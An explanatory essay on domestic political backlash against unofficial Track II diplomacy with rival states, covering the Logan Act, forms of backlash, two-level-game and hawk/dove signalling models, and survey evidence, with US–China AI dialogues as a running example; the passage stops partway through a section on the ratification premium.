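# Domestic political backlash against unofficial engagement with rival states

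## Unofficial contacts with rival states and how they come under attack

Unofficial engagement is contact on policy matters between people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. Most are scientists, think-tank researchers, or retired diplomats and military officers, but occasionally one is a private citizen with a cause. Backlash means the public attacks, investigations, legal threats or funding limits that some of them face at home because of that contact. Both date back to at least the 1790s. The US Congress outlawed one kind of private diplomacy in 1799, after an American doctor went to Paris on his own initiative to ease a quarrel with France.

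Unofficial contacts and the attacks on them matter for policy because they may affect later talks between governments. Private experts sometimes work on a subject for years before officials take it up, as American and Chinese experts did with AI. Attacks on those experts might make it harder for officials to start talks. Or the experts' work might make starting easier and give officials something to cite when critics attack them. It's also possible that neither makes much difference.

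### Who is in the room

Diplomats sort these contacts into "tracks" by who takes part. In official talks, or Track I, government representatives speak for their states. The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) treats that meeting as a start that needs unofficial dialogue alongside it.

Track II is organised unofficial dialogue among experts, scientists or former officials. Around the time of the Geneva meeting, a group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand to work on standards for testing military AI. Two of the Americans had described their plans beforehand in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In earlier rounds, the group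 had played through scenarios such as an autonomous weapon killing the other side's pilot by mistake, and had asked how anyone could prove afterwards that it was a mistake.

Track 1.5 dialogues mix unofficial participants with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the example of the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which two American think tanks ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. It brought together academics and both serving and retired government and military officials.

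Some unofficial engagement is private diplomacy that belongs to no track. In 1984, for example, the Reverend Jesse Jackson went to Cuba and negotiated a prisoner release with Fidel Castro outside any organised dialogue.

Talks can move from one track to another. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as official negotiations in 1993, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Track II participants also usually have close ties to their governments. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to meet them again afterwards. Transfer is the movement of ideas, texts, information or people from unofficial dialogue into official policy. It can happen through a confidential briefing or a memo, or when former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, as one participant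 put it to DefenseScoop.

That closeness makes a dialogue both useful and suspect, and some of the suspicion is reasonable. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that participants in AI dialogues could spread know-how with military uses or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. It also notes a complaint among US policymakers that Washington has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. One American in the Thailand group assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on them.

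### The Logan Act

American critics of private diplomacy can cite the Logan Act, which was a response to a private trip to France. In 1798, during the Quasi-War, an undeclared naval conflict with France, a Philadelphia Quaker and doctor named George Logan sailed to Paris. He carried a letter of introduction from Vice President Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition to President John Adams. In *The Logan Act and its Limits*, Hemel and Posner (2017) judge the trip arguably a success, since France lifted an embargo and released American ships and sailors. Adams and his party saw the trip as the opposition running its own foreign policy. Congress passed the act within months, and Adams signed it in January 1799.

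A US citizen violates the Act by doing all of the following:

- acting without the authority of the United States;
- carrying on "correspondence or intercourse", directly or indirectly, with a foreign government or one of its officers or agents;
- intending either to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Citizens may still ask a foreign government to make good an injury it has done them.

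On a fair reading, the Logan Act does not cover most Track II work. *The Logan Act* (2020), a formal Office of Legal Counsel opinion for the attorney general, sets out the Justice Department's own interpretation. Under that interpretation, general advocacy of an idea does not count as correspondence, and the executive branch can give its permission informally, even by approving a passport for a stated purpose. A dialogue whose American members brief the Pentagon before and after each meeting would be a strange target. Whether the foreign participants count as agents of their government is somewhat open to argument, since they may have close ties to it. Hemel and Posner would count only people who are clearly acting on behalf of a foreign government, but no court has settled the point.

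Prosecutors have obtained two indictments under the Logan Act in more than two centuries. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, for a newspaper article in favour of an independent western United States allied to France. Flournoy apparently fled, and the Office of Legal Counsel now thinks the article broke no law. In 1852 another grand jury indicted Jonas Levy, who had written to the president of Mexico urging him to reject a railway treaty that threatened Levy's concession. The prosecution dropped the case after the Mexican president refused to hand over the letter. Nobody has been convicted under the Act. The closest case was in 1950, when a court-martial convicted an American airman who had contacted the Soviet embassy in Switzerland on charges that included one modelled on the Act.

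Rice (2018), in *Nonenforcement by Accretion*, gives several overlapping reasons why no administration has used the Logan Act, a law designed to protect presidential power. A trial could make the defendant a martyr, and it would invite questions about what senior officials had themselves done before taking office. Presidents sometimes need private envoys and don't want anyone examining those arrangements. After so long a gap, the first real prosecution would also look arbitrary. Lawyers also doubt that the Act is constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) explains the free-speech problem and cites a federal court that found key terms of the Act vague in 1964. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the Act valid and enforceable. According to Rice, constitutional doubts had little influence on the administrations that declined to prosecute.

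Politicians and commentators now use the Logan Act mainly as an accusation. Ronald Reagan accused Jesse Jackson of violating it in 1984 and withdrew the accusation the following week. A Republican congressman made the same accusation against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, after she met the Syrian president in 2007, and critics of 47 Republican senators made it in 2015 over their open letter to Iran. In 2025 several conservatives accused Senator Chris Van Hollen of violating the Act by visiting a deported man in El Salvador, and Fox News quoted one asking why nobody had arrested the senator. The New York Sun's *The Logan Act, D.C.’s Favorite MacGuffin, Emerges in Abrego Garcia Deportation Drama* quoted another commentator, who called the Act a dead letter but thought it was politically useful to know about the trip.

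It is less clear how much such an accusation hurts. Hemel and Posner write that politicians have used it "to tar (though never to jail)" their opponents, but Rice thinks that violations carry few reputational consequences. The accused, however, are often senators, candidates and celebrities, who have supporters. A mid-career scientist who depends on grants or a security clearance may have more to lose.

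### Four forms of backlash

Public accusation is the easiest form of attack because it requires no legal power. It can change who is willing to come to a meeting and whether a serving official still wants to hear about it afterwards, but it cannot stop the meeting. A recent example is the attack on an April 2026 panel at the US Capitol with Chinese AI scientists.

Legislative investigation goes further, because a committee can summon witnesses and demand papers. The people under investigation lose time and have to pay lawyers, and their names and private letters can end up on the public record, which is awkward for dialogues that rely on confidentiality. The best-known American case is the Senate's investigation in the early 1960s of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. Legislators can also press the executive to act. As early as 1803 a Senate committee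 recommended criminal charges against several prominent American lawyers who had advised Spain in a dispute with the United States, though the full Senate never took up the recommendation. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate an alleged Chinese campaign against American data centres (Nomani 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). He was not targeting participants in dialogues, but a senator could make the same kind of request about those participants.

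Legal and visa restrictions can prevent people from attending unofficial meetings. In 1917 the State Department refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, and the secretary of state warned that attending would violate the Logan Act. The Act thus helped discourage attendance without any prosecution. Other laws now pose more of the threat. On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded citizens and foreigners that agents of a foreign power must register or face up to five years in prison, though it named nobody (Hampton, 2026, *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*). Later that year prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen with collecting intelligence during visits to the United States under the cover of think-tank work (CBS News, 2026, *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S*). That may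 be an ordinary spying case and isn't in itself backlash, but it gives hosts and visa officers a reason to hesitate over other think-tank visitors, on whom Track II depends.

Limits on money or employment are the least public form of attack. According to an article in Canadian Government Executive, foundations and some governments have traditionally paid for Track II, and the sums are comparatively small, mostly for airfares and meeting costs. With so few funders, losing one or two nervous ones may be enough to end a series of meetings. Inclusive Peace (2023), in research on peace processes in two countries, also found that sporadic funding hampered transfer. A university or laboratory can remove a scientist from a dialogue without any public event by forbidding contact with a rival state's institutions.

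Backlash can also change what a dialogue can achieve without ending it, an effect that a count of meetings would not show. Officials are the participants most exposed to criticism at home, so they may be the first to leave. Those who remain may think more independently, but their results are harder to pass on to governments, because officials neither know nor trust the participants. Canadian Government Executive calls this trade-off the "Autonomy Dilemma".

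### Three readings and what each predicts

According to the chilling claim, backlash against unofficial contacts makes later official talks less likely or narrower. It could do so by reducing the number of unofficial dialogues, or by showing officials and leaders the backlash they would face if they proposed talks themselves. If the claim is true, we would expect people to decline invitations they would have accepted before an attack, and officials to stop taking briefings. We would also expect drafts and memos to show someone cutting a topic from an agenda and giving domestic criticism as the reason. The strongest evidence would be a decline in official contact on the subjects that critics attacked, but not on comparable subjects they ignored.

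The groundwork claim is that earlier unofficial contacts help officials start talks and withstand criticism of them. A version of it dates to 1981, when the US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term Track II. A Princeton University policy report quotes Montville as saying that part of the purpose was to make it "safer for political leaders to take risks for peace." Support from credible people gives leaders political cover, which reduces the political damage they suffer at home for talking to a rival. If the claim is right, phrases and definitions from private meetings should appear later in official texts, and officials should remember where they got them. Leaders under attack should also cite the retired generals and scientists who talked to the rival before they did.

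An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI probably would not have been on the list of results from the November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The participant had a stake in the answer and was guessing about what would have happened otherwise. Specialists tend to claim less. Jones (2026) argues in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements* that such dialogues rarely lead directly to an agreement and more often open avenues or give the parties room to consider new ideas. When Inclusive Peace asked practitioners for examples of successful transfer, the answers lacked detail and were often somewhat cynical.

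The chilling and groundwork claims can both be true, and one route of the chilling claim depends on the groundwork claim. Wrecking unofficial dialogues can harm official talks only if the dialogues contribute to them. Even if they contribute nothing, the attacks could still discourage official talks directly, because a leader who sees what happened to the scientists might hold back to avoid the same treatment.

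Alternatively, leaders may base decisions about official talks on other things, such as a military scare, a trade deal or an election, in which case the backlash makes no difference. Official talks would then start and stop with summits and crises, whether or not anyone had attacked the unofficial ones, and records of the decisions would barely mention the critics. Official talks would also begin about as often on subjects that no private group had prepared as on subjects that one had, which would count against the claim that unofficial contacts lay the groundwork for them.

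### Why the effect is hard to see

The deterrent effect of these attacks is hard to measure because talks that nobody proposed leave no record. An aide might watch a hostile hearing and decide not to write a memo suggesting talks, and the archive would not show it. The dialogues are confidential by design, so the people who declined to attend are also hard to count. Even where records exist, measurement is difficult. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* points out that each dialogue is different and that funders, organisers and others want to measure different things.

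Critics attack unofficial contacts most when relations are already bad, and bad relations also discourage governments from talking. Logan went to Paris during a naval conflict, and the Office of Legal Counsel observes that accusations under the Logan Act come particularly at times of diplomatic controversy.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Relations are good for ten years and bad for ten. Critics attack unofficial contacts in two of the good years and eight of the bad ones. Governments open talks in half of the good years and none of the bad ones, regardless of whether critics attack. Talks therefore open in one of the ten years with attacks and four of the ten without. Attacks appear to strongly deter talks, but the difference arises only because attacks are more common when relations are bad.

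The opposite error is also possible. Critics have little reason to attack a dialogue that no official listens to. If they target the influential ones, those dialogues will show more official follow-up than the ones they ignore, and backlash will look harmless. The claim that dialogues lay groundwork is open to a similar error, because organisers may choose subjects that governments were about to take up anyway.

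Researchers can partly separate the effects of criticism from those of bad relations. Survey experiments can assign criticism at random, which rules out bad relations as the explanation, but the respondents are judging imaginary leaders. Historians can sometimes find a document in which an official argued against a meeting and explained why. Researchers can also study real attacks by comparing similar research topics or scientists, some under attack and some not, provided the critics didn't choose their targets for reasons that also affect the outcome.

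## What theories of domestic politics predict

The best-known theories of diplomacy and domestic politics are about leaders and hardly cover private citizens. But they explain how criticism at home could stop a leader from talking to a rival, and why it sometimes doesn't.

### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes a two-level game, in which a leader plays at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one table, and legislators, party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both, and a concession that makes sense abroad can be ruinous at home.

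Robert Putnam's main example is a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. A faction in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted at home. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. So although domestic politics can obstruct international talks, the talks can also help a domestic faction win a policy it could not have won alone.

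The central concept is the win-set, the set of all deals that would gain enough support at home if people had to accept or reject them as they stood. Putnam defines ratification as any domestic process, with or without a vote, that a deal needs for approval or implementation, so a ministry, a trade union or public opinion can in effect refuse to ratify. This broad definition matters for talks on AI, which may produce nothing more formal than a joint statement.

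Suppose that possible deals lie on a line from 0, the best for China, to 100, the best for the United States. Americans would accept any deal at 40 or above and the Chinese side any deal at 60 or below, so a deal between 40 and 60 could pass in both countries. If critics of the talks shrink the American win-set by raising its minimum to 50, an agreement is still possible, and it will be at least as good for the United States as the old midpoint. If they raise the minimum to 65, no deal can pass in both countries, even if both governments want one.

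Visible limits at home can strengthen a negotiator, because "I'd like to, but I could never get it accepted at home" is a good argument if the other side believes it. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Clare (2013) also argues, in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, that a rival may concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because a dove who comes home with nothing may lose office to someone worse for the rival.

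The advantage helps a leader who is already negotiating, but does little for one who has not dared to start. The rival may also doubt that the leader can keep a promise, and so demand more in return or decline to make a deal. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader breaks a promise because it failed to win domestic approval, and he thinks that fear of it can damage cooperation as much as fear of deliberate cheating.

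Putnam argues that backlash can shrink a win-set because publicity brings in people who often lose little if there is no agreement, while the diplomats and businesses who need a deal were already paying attention. He thinks this happened to both sides over the Panama Canal, and that it is one reason diplomats value secrecy. Negotiations can also end because rejection is expected, before anyone formally rejects anything. The US and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages in the 1980s, but their talks collapsed as soon as they became public. This example is the closest Putnam's article comes to the chilling claim, although the talks were secret dealings between governments and there were good reasons to object to them.

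An international agreement doesn't always get harder to reach when more people at home join the argument. On some issues, people disagree only about how much to risk a deadlock, and hawks narrow the range of deals that can pass. On others, people want different things from a deal. Putnam imagines a country where 45% would accept deal A but not deal B, another 45% would accept B but not A, and 10% would accept either. Both deals have 55% support. If 90% would accept only A, only A can pass, so the more united country has fewer options. AI may partly resemble the divided case. An American who fears losing a race with China and one who fears losing control of the technology could want different things from a negotiation, and a public dispute might draw in both.

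### Why hawks may find it easier to make peace

Richard Nixon had a long anti-communist record when he visited China in 1972, and political scientists have since tried to explain why leaders with such records can engage with rivals without a backlash. The usual explanation is that voters have less information than leaders. They know less about the state of the world, and they can't simply take a leader's word for it because they also don't know exactly what the leader wants. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) finds conditions under which a governing party's electoral prospects improve the more out of character its proposal is.

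An earlier version of the model, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), explains the mechanism. A party's preferred policy is the sum of its long-standing position, a shift caused by internal party politics, and a shift caused by outside circumstances. Voters know the long-standing position and see the proposal, but they can't observe the two shifts separately, so they attribute part of any gap between position and proposal to each. They learn little when a conciliatory party proposes conciliation, because the gap is small, but when a hard-line party does so, the gap is wide and they conclude that circumstances have probably changed.

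A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Voters start with a prior probability of 0.5 that a deal with a rival is good. They also estimate how often each kind of leader would endorse good and bad deals.

| Leader | Chance of endorsing a good deal | Chance of endorsing a bad deal | Probability that an endorsed deal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 0.54 |
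| Hawk | 0.60 | 0.10 | about 0.86 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability that a deal is both good and endorsed by the probability that it is endorsed at all. For the dove, that is (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80), or 0.475 / 0.875. For the hawk, it is 0.30 / 0.35. The dove's support barely changes voters' initial estimate of 0.5 that the deal is good, because the dove would probably have supported a bad deal too. The hawk's support raises that estimate much more, because the hawk is six times as likely to support a good deal as a bad one.

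But the hawk in this example turns down 40% of good deals, while the dove turns down only 5%. The reluctance that makes hawks believable also makes them less likely to pursue a deal. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, describes this as a trade-off between credibility at home and motivation abroad.

Hawks may also have an electoral motive for pursuing diplomacy. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that learn over two periods whether they can cooperate. According to Goldfien's summary of Schultz, a hawkish party that pursues diplomacy moves towards the centre, which may appeal to the median voter. A dovish party may instead have an incentive to look tougher than it is. Goldfien finds considerable support in earlier research, including survey experiments, for the hawk's advantage at home.

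This may not apply to US–China talks on AI. In the 1995 version of the model, the unlikely party has the advantage when the policy change is large and rare, while moderate versions of a policy are more likely to come from the party that always favoured it. Recognising communist China was a large change, but a first meeting of officials to exchange views on AI risk is a small one, so a dove might manage it about as easily as a hawk.

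The argument also assumes that the disagreement is about facts. In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, where they could not. If critics object to talks because they think China might gain from them, a hawk's endorsement is evidence that the risk is worth taking. It is much weaker evidence for critics who consider any dealings with the Chinese government wrong.

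Success also depends on the other side. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks 2022) argues that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may have liabilities abroad that could offset their advantage at home. Goldfien thinks that this depends on whether the leader faces elections. Voters can punish a democratic leader, so credibility with them is valuable, and foreign governments know it. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about. A leader who doesn't face voters has less need to persuade the public, so a dove is free to act on a preference for cooperation. Goldfien adds that powerful insiders in such regimes tend to know a lot about foreign affairs already, so a hawk is no better able to convince them. The most promising pairing would then be a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. In the US–China case, public backlash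 should matter mainly on the American side.

Goldfien tests this on two cases, the end of the Cold War under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and peace between Israel and Egypt under Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. Both had the favoured pairing and succeeded, so they can show how the pairing might work but not how often it fails. The labels also vary by author. Goldfien counts Sadat as a dove, while Cukierman and Tommasi listed him among their hawks. If a leader can be labelled either way, it is rather easy to find cases that fit.

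### A simple rule for starting talks

Most of these models are about reaching a deal or selling one, and the chilling claim is about whether talks begin at all. Putnam gets close to that earlier decision when he discusses the leader's own interests. A leader is more likely to put an agreement forward if it will use up less political capital and bring larger political returns. A crude version of the same idea, applied to opening talks, is that a leader starts talks if

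pB − c > 0

where p is the chance that the talks succeed, B is the benefit to the leader if they do, and c is the political cost at home of holding them. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | p | B | c | pB − c | Do talks start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little criticism, no groundwork | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Backlash, no groundwork | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | −1 | No |
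| Backlash, with groundwork | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Backlash after a military scare, no groundwork | 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

In this example, backlash that doubles the political damage stops the talks, but they go ahead after all if unofficial groundwork raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. Backlash discourages talks and groundwork encourages them, but someone who saw only that talks took place would miss both effects.

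In the last row, a scare doubles the benefit of talking, and the talks go ahead despite the backlash. But if the benefit were only 5, talks would not start even with little criticism, since 0.3 × 5 is less than 2. Backlash changes only decisions that were already close, so it might have no visible effect for years and then a large one.

The first and third rows both give 1, so if the groundwork laid by a dialogue provokes the backlash, the leader is no better off than with neither. Groundwork helps on balance only if it raises the chance of success, multiplied by the benefit, by more than it raises the cost.

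The rule treats the domestic penalty for talks as fixed, but Goldfien cites research in which the public penalizes leaders it thinks have cooperated too much with a rival. If that penalty is larger when the rival gives nothing back, groundwork that makes talks more likely to succeed also lowers the expected penalty. The penalty also depends on the leader's standing. One study that Goldfien cites found that dovish presidents may pursue diplomacy when they are comfortably ahead in the polls, presumably because they can withstand some criticism.

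The rule also treats talks as a single yes-or-no choice, but an agenda usually has several items, each with its own chance of success and downside. A leader under attack might keep the meeting but drop the item that critics dislike, which is the other half of the chilling claim.

Sometimes a leader blocks an agreement that the public and legislature would accept. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also have accepted. Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations. A historian who looked only at the vocal opposition in the Senate could easily blame those senators instead of Wilson.

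### What dialogues pass on to officials

If groundwork makes official talks more likely to succeed, it must do so by giving officials something they can use. The most useful things to transfer are probably draft language, knowledge of the other side's limits, trained people and credible supporters.

Draft language saves time and reduces the risk that a first proposal contains something the other side can't accept. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) report in *Oslo and Its Aftermath* that an Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried out some of its ideas at the negotiating table, but the summit ended without an agreement.

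What participants in unofficial talks learn about the other side's domestic limits may be worth more than any text they draft. Governments are bad at reading each other's domestic politics. At the Bonn summit in 1978, most American officials did not understand Schmidt's strategy at home, and Putnam quotes a study of international crises which found that decision makers seldom tried to assess the other side's politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried. People who have met their counterparts for years might know which proposals have no chance in the other capital. But they might also be misled, because negotiators have an incentive to exaggerate their limits at home, and participants with close ties to a government could do so on its behalf.

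Putnam gives one example of what direct contact with the other side's domestic groups can achieve. In 1977, Italian trade unions and left-wing parties strongly opposed the International Monetary Fund's demands for austerity. The Fund's negotiator met with them, then reshaped the proposal around long-term investment and recovery while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed when factions within the party quarrelled. However, the negotiator was an official, and Italy was not the Fund's rival.

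People take knowledge with them when they join a government or advise its officials, and organisers seem to rely on this most. Çuhadar and Dayton listed 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004 and asked practitioners how they hoped to influence officials. Some sent recommendations to decision makers, lobbied, gave their group a standing advisory role or brought in foreigners for leverage. The most popular method was choosing the right participants, usually a mix of experts and politically influential people. Yet most of the practitioners had only vague ideas about how those participants would then change anything, and showed little interest in learning how official decisions were made.

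The evidence that transfer works is thin. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem and found that they affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome. It found one successful transfer to an outcome, where the organisers had carried out their transfer strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. The organisers controlled only the first of these conditions. Transfer also suffered when ideas and people moved into official negotiations more readily on one side than the other. US–China dialogues could have the same problem if, for example, the Chinese participants report directly to a ministry while the Americans struggle to get a meeting.

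Çuhadar and Dayton's data also suggest that unofficial work partly follows official talks, apparently because people draft agreements when they think one might be signed. They counted 28 projects aimed at producing ideas for agreements between the Oslo accord of 1993 and the start of the second Palestinian uprising in 2000, and only 9 afterward. The later period was shorter, but each period had 14 projects aimed at building relationships.

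Most of this research is on peace processes, and it's not obvious how well it applies to two large powers discussing a technology. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, Dalia Dassa Kaye's study of regional security dialogues, criticizes the literature for staying mostly within the field of conflict resolution. Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020), in *Transfer 2.0*, argue that the concept of transfer applies beyond Track II workshops, but they extend it only to other ways of taking part in peace negotiations. One reason to expect transfer to be easier in AI is that officials may need technical help from outsiders more than negotiators over Jerusalem did.

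### Political cover and taint

Unlike the other things that dialogues supply, credible supporters have to be public to help. A negotiator can use a draft text without making it public, but a retired general who supports the talks provides political cover only if critics and voters know about that support. In the decision rule, cover reduces c.

If the hawk-and-dove argument is right, support is most persuasive when it comes from someone the audience expected to object. The argument can reasonably be applied to advisers and experts because, as Goldfien notes, it grew out of Randall Calvert's work on biased political advice. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre before joining the dialogue in Thailand, might therefore provide more cover than someone who has campaigned for arms control for decades, even if the campaigner knows more about the subject. Democratic doves seem to understand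 this, and Goldfien points out that they often have an incentive to appoint hawkish advisers to improve their image. Support from an institution can also help. In Putnam's account of the 1978 stimulus plan, one reluctant German said he had come round to it because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had backed it.

Backlash can destroy this kind of credibility without changing anyone's mind about the deal. Suppose the hawk in the earlier example is a sceptical scientist, who would endorse a good deal with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Critics then persuade voters that the scientist has grown too close to Chinese hosts, and voters now put the chance that the scientist would endorse a bad deal at 0.5. After an endorsement, they would be only about 55% sure that the deal is good, hardly more than if the dove had endorsed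 it.

Taint does more than make the scientist's support useless. Association with the dialogue makes people like the idea less than if they had never heard who supported it. If voters come to believe that the dialogue is a channel for Chinese influence, they might think its members more likely to endorse a bad deal (with probability 0.8, for example) than a good one (0.6). An endorsement would then lower voters' estimate of the probability that the deal is good from 0.5 to about 0.43. A leader who wanted the deal would do better not to mention where it came from.

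Putnam describes a related effect, negative reverberation, in which foreign pressure produces a domestic backlash. This is more likely if people see the source of the pressure as an adversary. He thinks it happens less often than foreign pressure that helps, mainly because governments avoid pushing in public when they know it will backfire. Participants in a joint US–Chinese dialogue can't avoid backlash as easily, because a joint document has Chinese names on it by design, and an opponent can present it as China's proposal whatever the Americans contributed.

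An idea from unofficial talks therefore seems most likely to give officials political cover when its supporters were known as sceptics before they met the other side, and when the argument is over whether talks would work. The idea seems most likely to be tainted when the public first hears of it through an attack on the people who discussed it, or when critics can point to foreign money or a text written jointly with the rival. Officials can avoid some of the taint by adopting the idea without naming its source, but they then lose the cover, and researchers lose the evidence that the idea came from unofficial talks.

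### Applying theories about leaders to private citizens

These models were not built to explain attacks on scientists and retired officials, so their predictions about such attacks are inferences. In Putnam's basic model, the chief negotiator is the only formal link between the domestic and international tables. Putnam admits that leaving out direct contact between domestic groups on the two sides is a considerable simplification, and that it misleads most when an issue has low political visibility and the governments negotiate often. Meetings between AI experts before the subject became contentious fit the first condition, but they fit the second less well.

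Private citizens also send weaker signals than leaders do. A president who proposes a deal is committed to a policy and risks losing an election. Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 model depends on signals that have these consequences for the sender. A professor who signs a statement in favour of talks commits nobody to a policy. Most voters have never heard of the professor, who therefore has no hawkish reputation to act against, and they may judge the professor by their employer or by whatever critics say first.

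Backlash would change this by giving the professor something to lose. Endorsing a dialogue when it might mean losing a grant shows that the person is sincere. But voters already believe that committed doves are sincere, so the risk adds little to a dove's endorsement. A sceptic who joined out of mild curiosity also has less reason to put up with an investigation than someone who has devoted a career to the cause. If the sceptics leave first, the dialogue loses the members whose support was most valuable to a leader, even if attendance hardly falls.

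It's also unclear how much a leader should learn from watching the attacks. A scientist without a party or a press office is an easy target, so what happens to scientists may exaggerate what would happen to a president. The lesson should also depend on whether the leader is a dove or a hawk. A dove who sees critics call a physicist naive about China can expect the same accusation, which would sound implausible if made against a hawk. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary who was both a critic and a negotiator in 2026, may have had this advantage. If the models carry over at all, backlash should deter dovish leaders from official talks much more than hawkish ones, and a study that doesn't separate the two groups could find almost no effect.

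## What survey experiments and polls show

Survey experiments can compare hawks with doves in a way that history rarely allows. Researchers write a short story about an imaginary leader, change one detail at random from reader to reader, and compare the answers. They have mostly used this method to study attitudes toward presidents and foreign rulers. Nobody seems to have used it to study attitudes toward the scientists and retired officials who talk to a rival unofficially, so the experiments are only indirect evidence for or against the chilling and groundwork claims. Polls are even less direct, but they give some idea of how much public hostility a leader would risk by opening talks with China.

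### Hawks, doves and the American public

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran a series of experiments to test whether hawks have an advantage at home when they reach out to an enemy. Earlier evidence was mixed, but they found that hawks are better placed than doves to start a reconciliation. The reasons they later gave match the models in the previous section. Most research on this advantage has used American respondents, which is less of a drawback than usual if public backlash matters mainly on the American side.

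This is probably the best experimental support for the prediction that backlash holds back doves more than hawks. But the finding concerns a president's reputation, so it doesn't show what happens when critics attack a president, let alone an unofficial participant such as a physicist.

In 2021 the same two researchers reversed the question and asked how Americans react when a rival's leader makes the first move. They ran two experiments, with 2,186 and 2,389 US adults. Respondents read a story set in 2027 in which the United States and Russia compete in the Arctic and the Russian president announces that he is closing military bases there. Half read that he was known for favouring military solutions, and half that he was known for favouring diplomatic ones. He closed either one base or all but two, depending on the version. In one experiment the United States began with nine Arctic bases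 to Russia's seven, and in the other the numbers were swapped.

Respondents then chose whether the US president should build more American bases, keep the same number or close some. The researchers counted a preference for closing some as support for reciprocating.

| Who was stronger in the Arctic at the start | Support for reciprocating a small gesture | Support for reciprocating a large gesture | Extra support if the Russian was a dove, small gesture | Extra support if the Russian was a dove, large gesture |
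|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 45% | 16 points | 12 points |
| Russia | 18% | 44% | 3 points (not significant) | 6 points |

Respondents generally preferred to deal with a foreign dove, but when a small gesture would have left their own country behind, they wanted to keep their bases whichever leader made the gesture. In both experiments, respondents were 31 points more likely to think that a leader who made a small gesture wanted peace if that leader was a dove. Believing that the Russian leader was sincere raised support for reciprocating by 16 points when the United States was ahead, but by only about 5 when it was behind.

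That could be a problem for AI diplomacy, because many Americans think their country is behind in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was. 18% considered them about equal, and a third weren't sure. If the Arctic result carries over, Americans might resist matching a Chinese limit on AI even if they were convinced that China meant it. Sincerity is one of the main things people can vouch for after years of meeting Chinese counterparts, but it might not be what worries the public. However, a first meeting to exchange views gives up much less than closing bases does.

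The researchers also raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that people might like a gesture from a foreign dove but lose confidence in it if they see the dove under attack at home. If Chinese officials think the same way, an attack in Washington could discourage talks by making the Americans look unable to deliver, even if it deterred no American leader. Testing this would require an experiment with Chinese respondents, preferably officials.

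### The price a dove pays

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) study the hawk's advantage with a formal model and a comparison of four arms control treaties rather than a survey. They conclude that doves can get agreements through, but have to give up more than hawks do.

In the model, each American politician *i* values a level of military spending as

U = (1 − m) + gᵢ × m / (m + f)

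where m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and gᵢ is how much the politician values international gains compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a higher g. Take invented numbers in which both countries spend 0.25. A politician with g = 1 is content with 0.25. A dove with g = 0.64 would prefer to spend only 0.15, even if the rival cut nothing at all.

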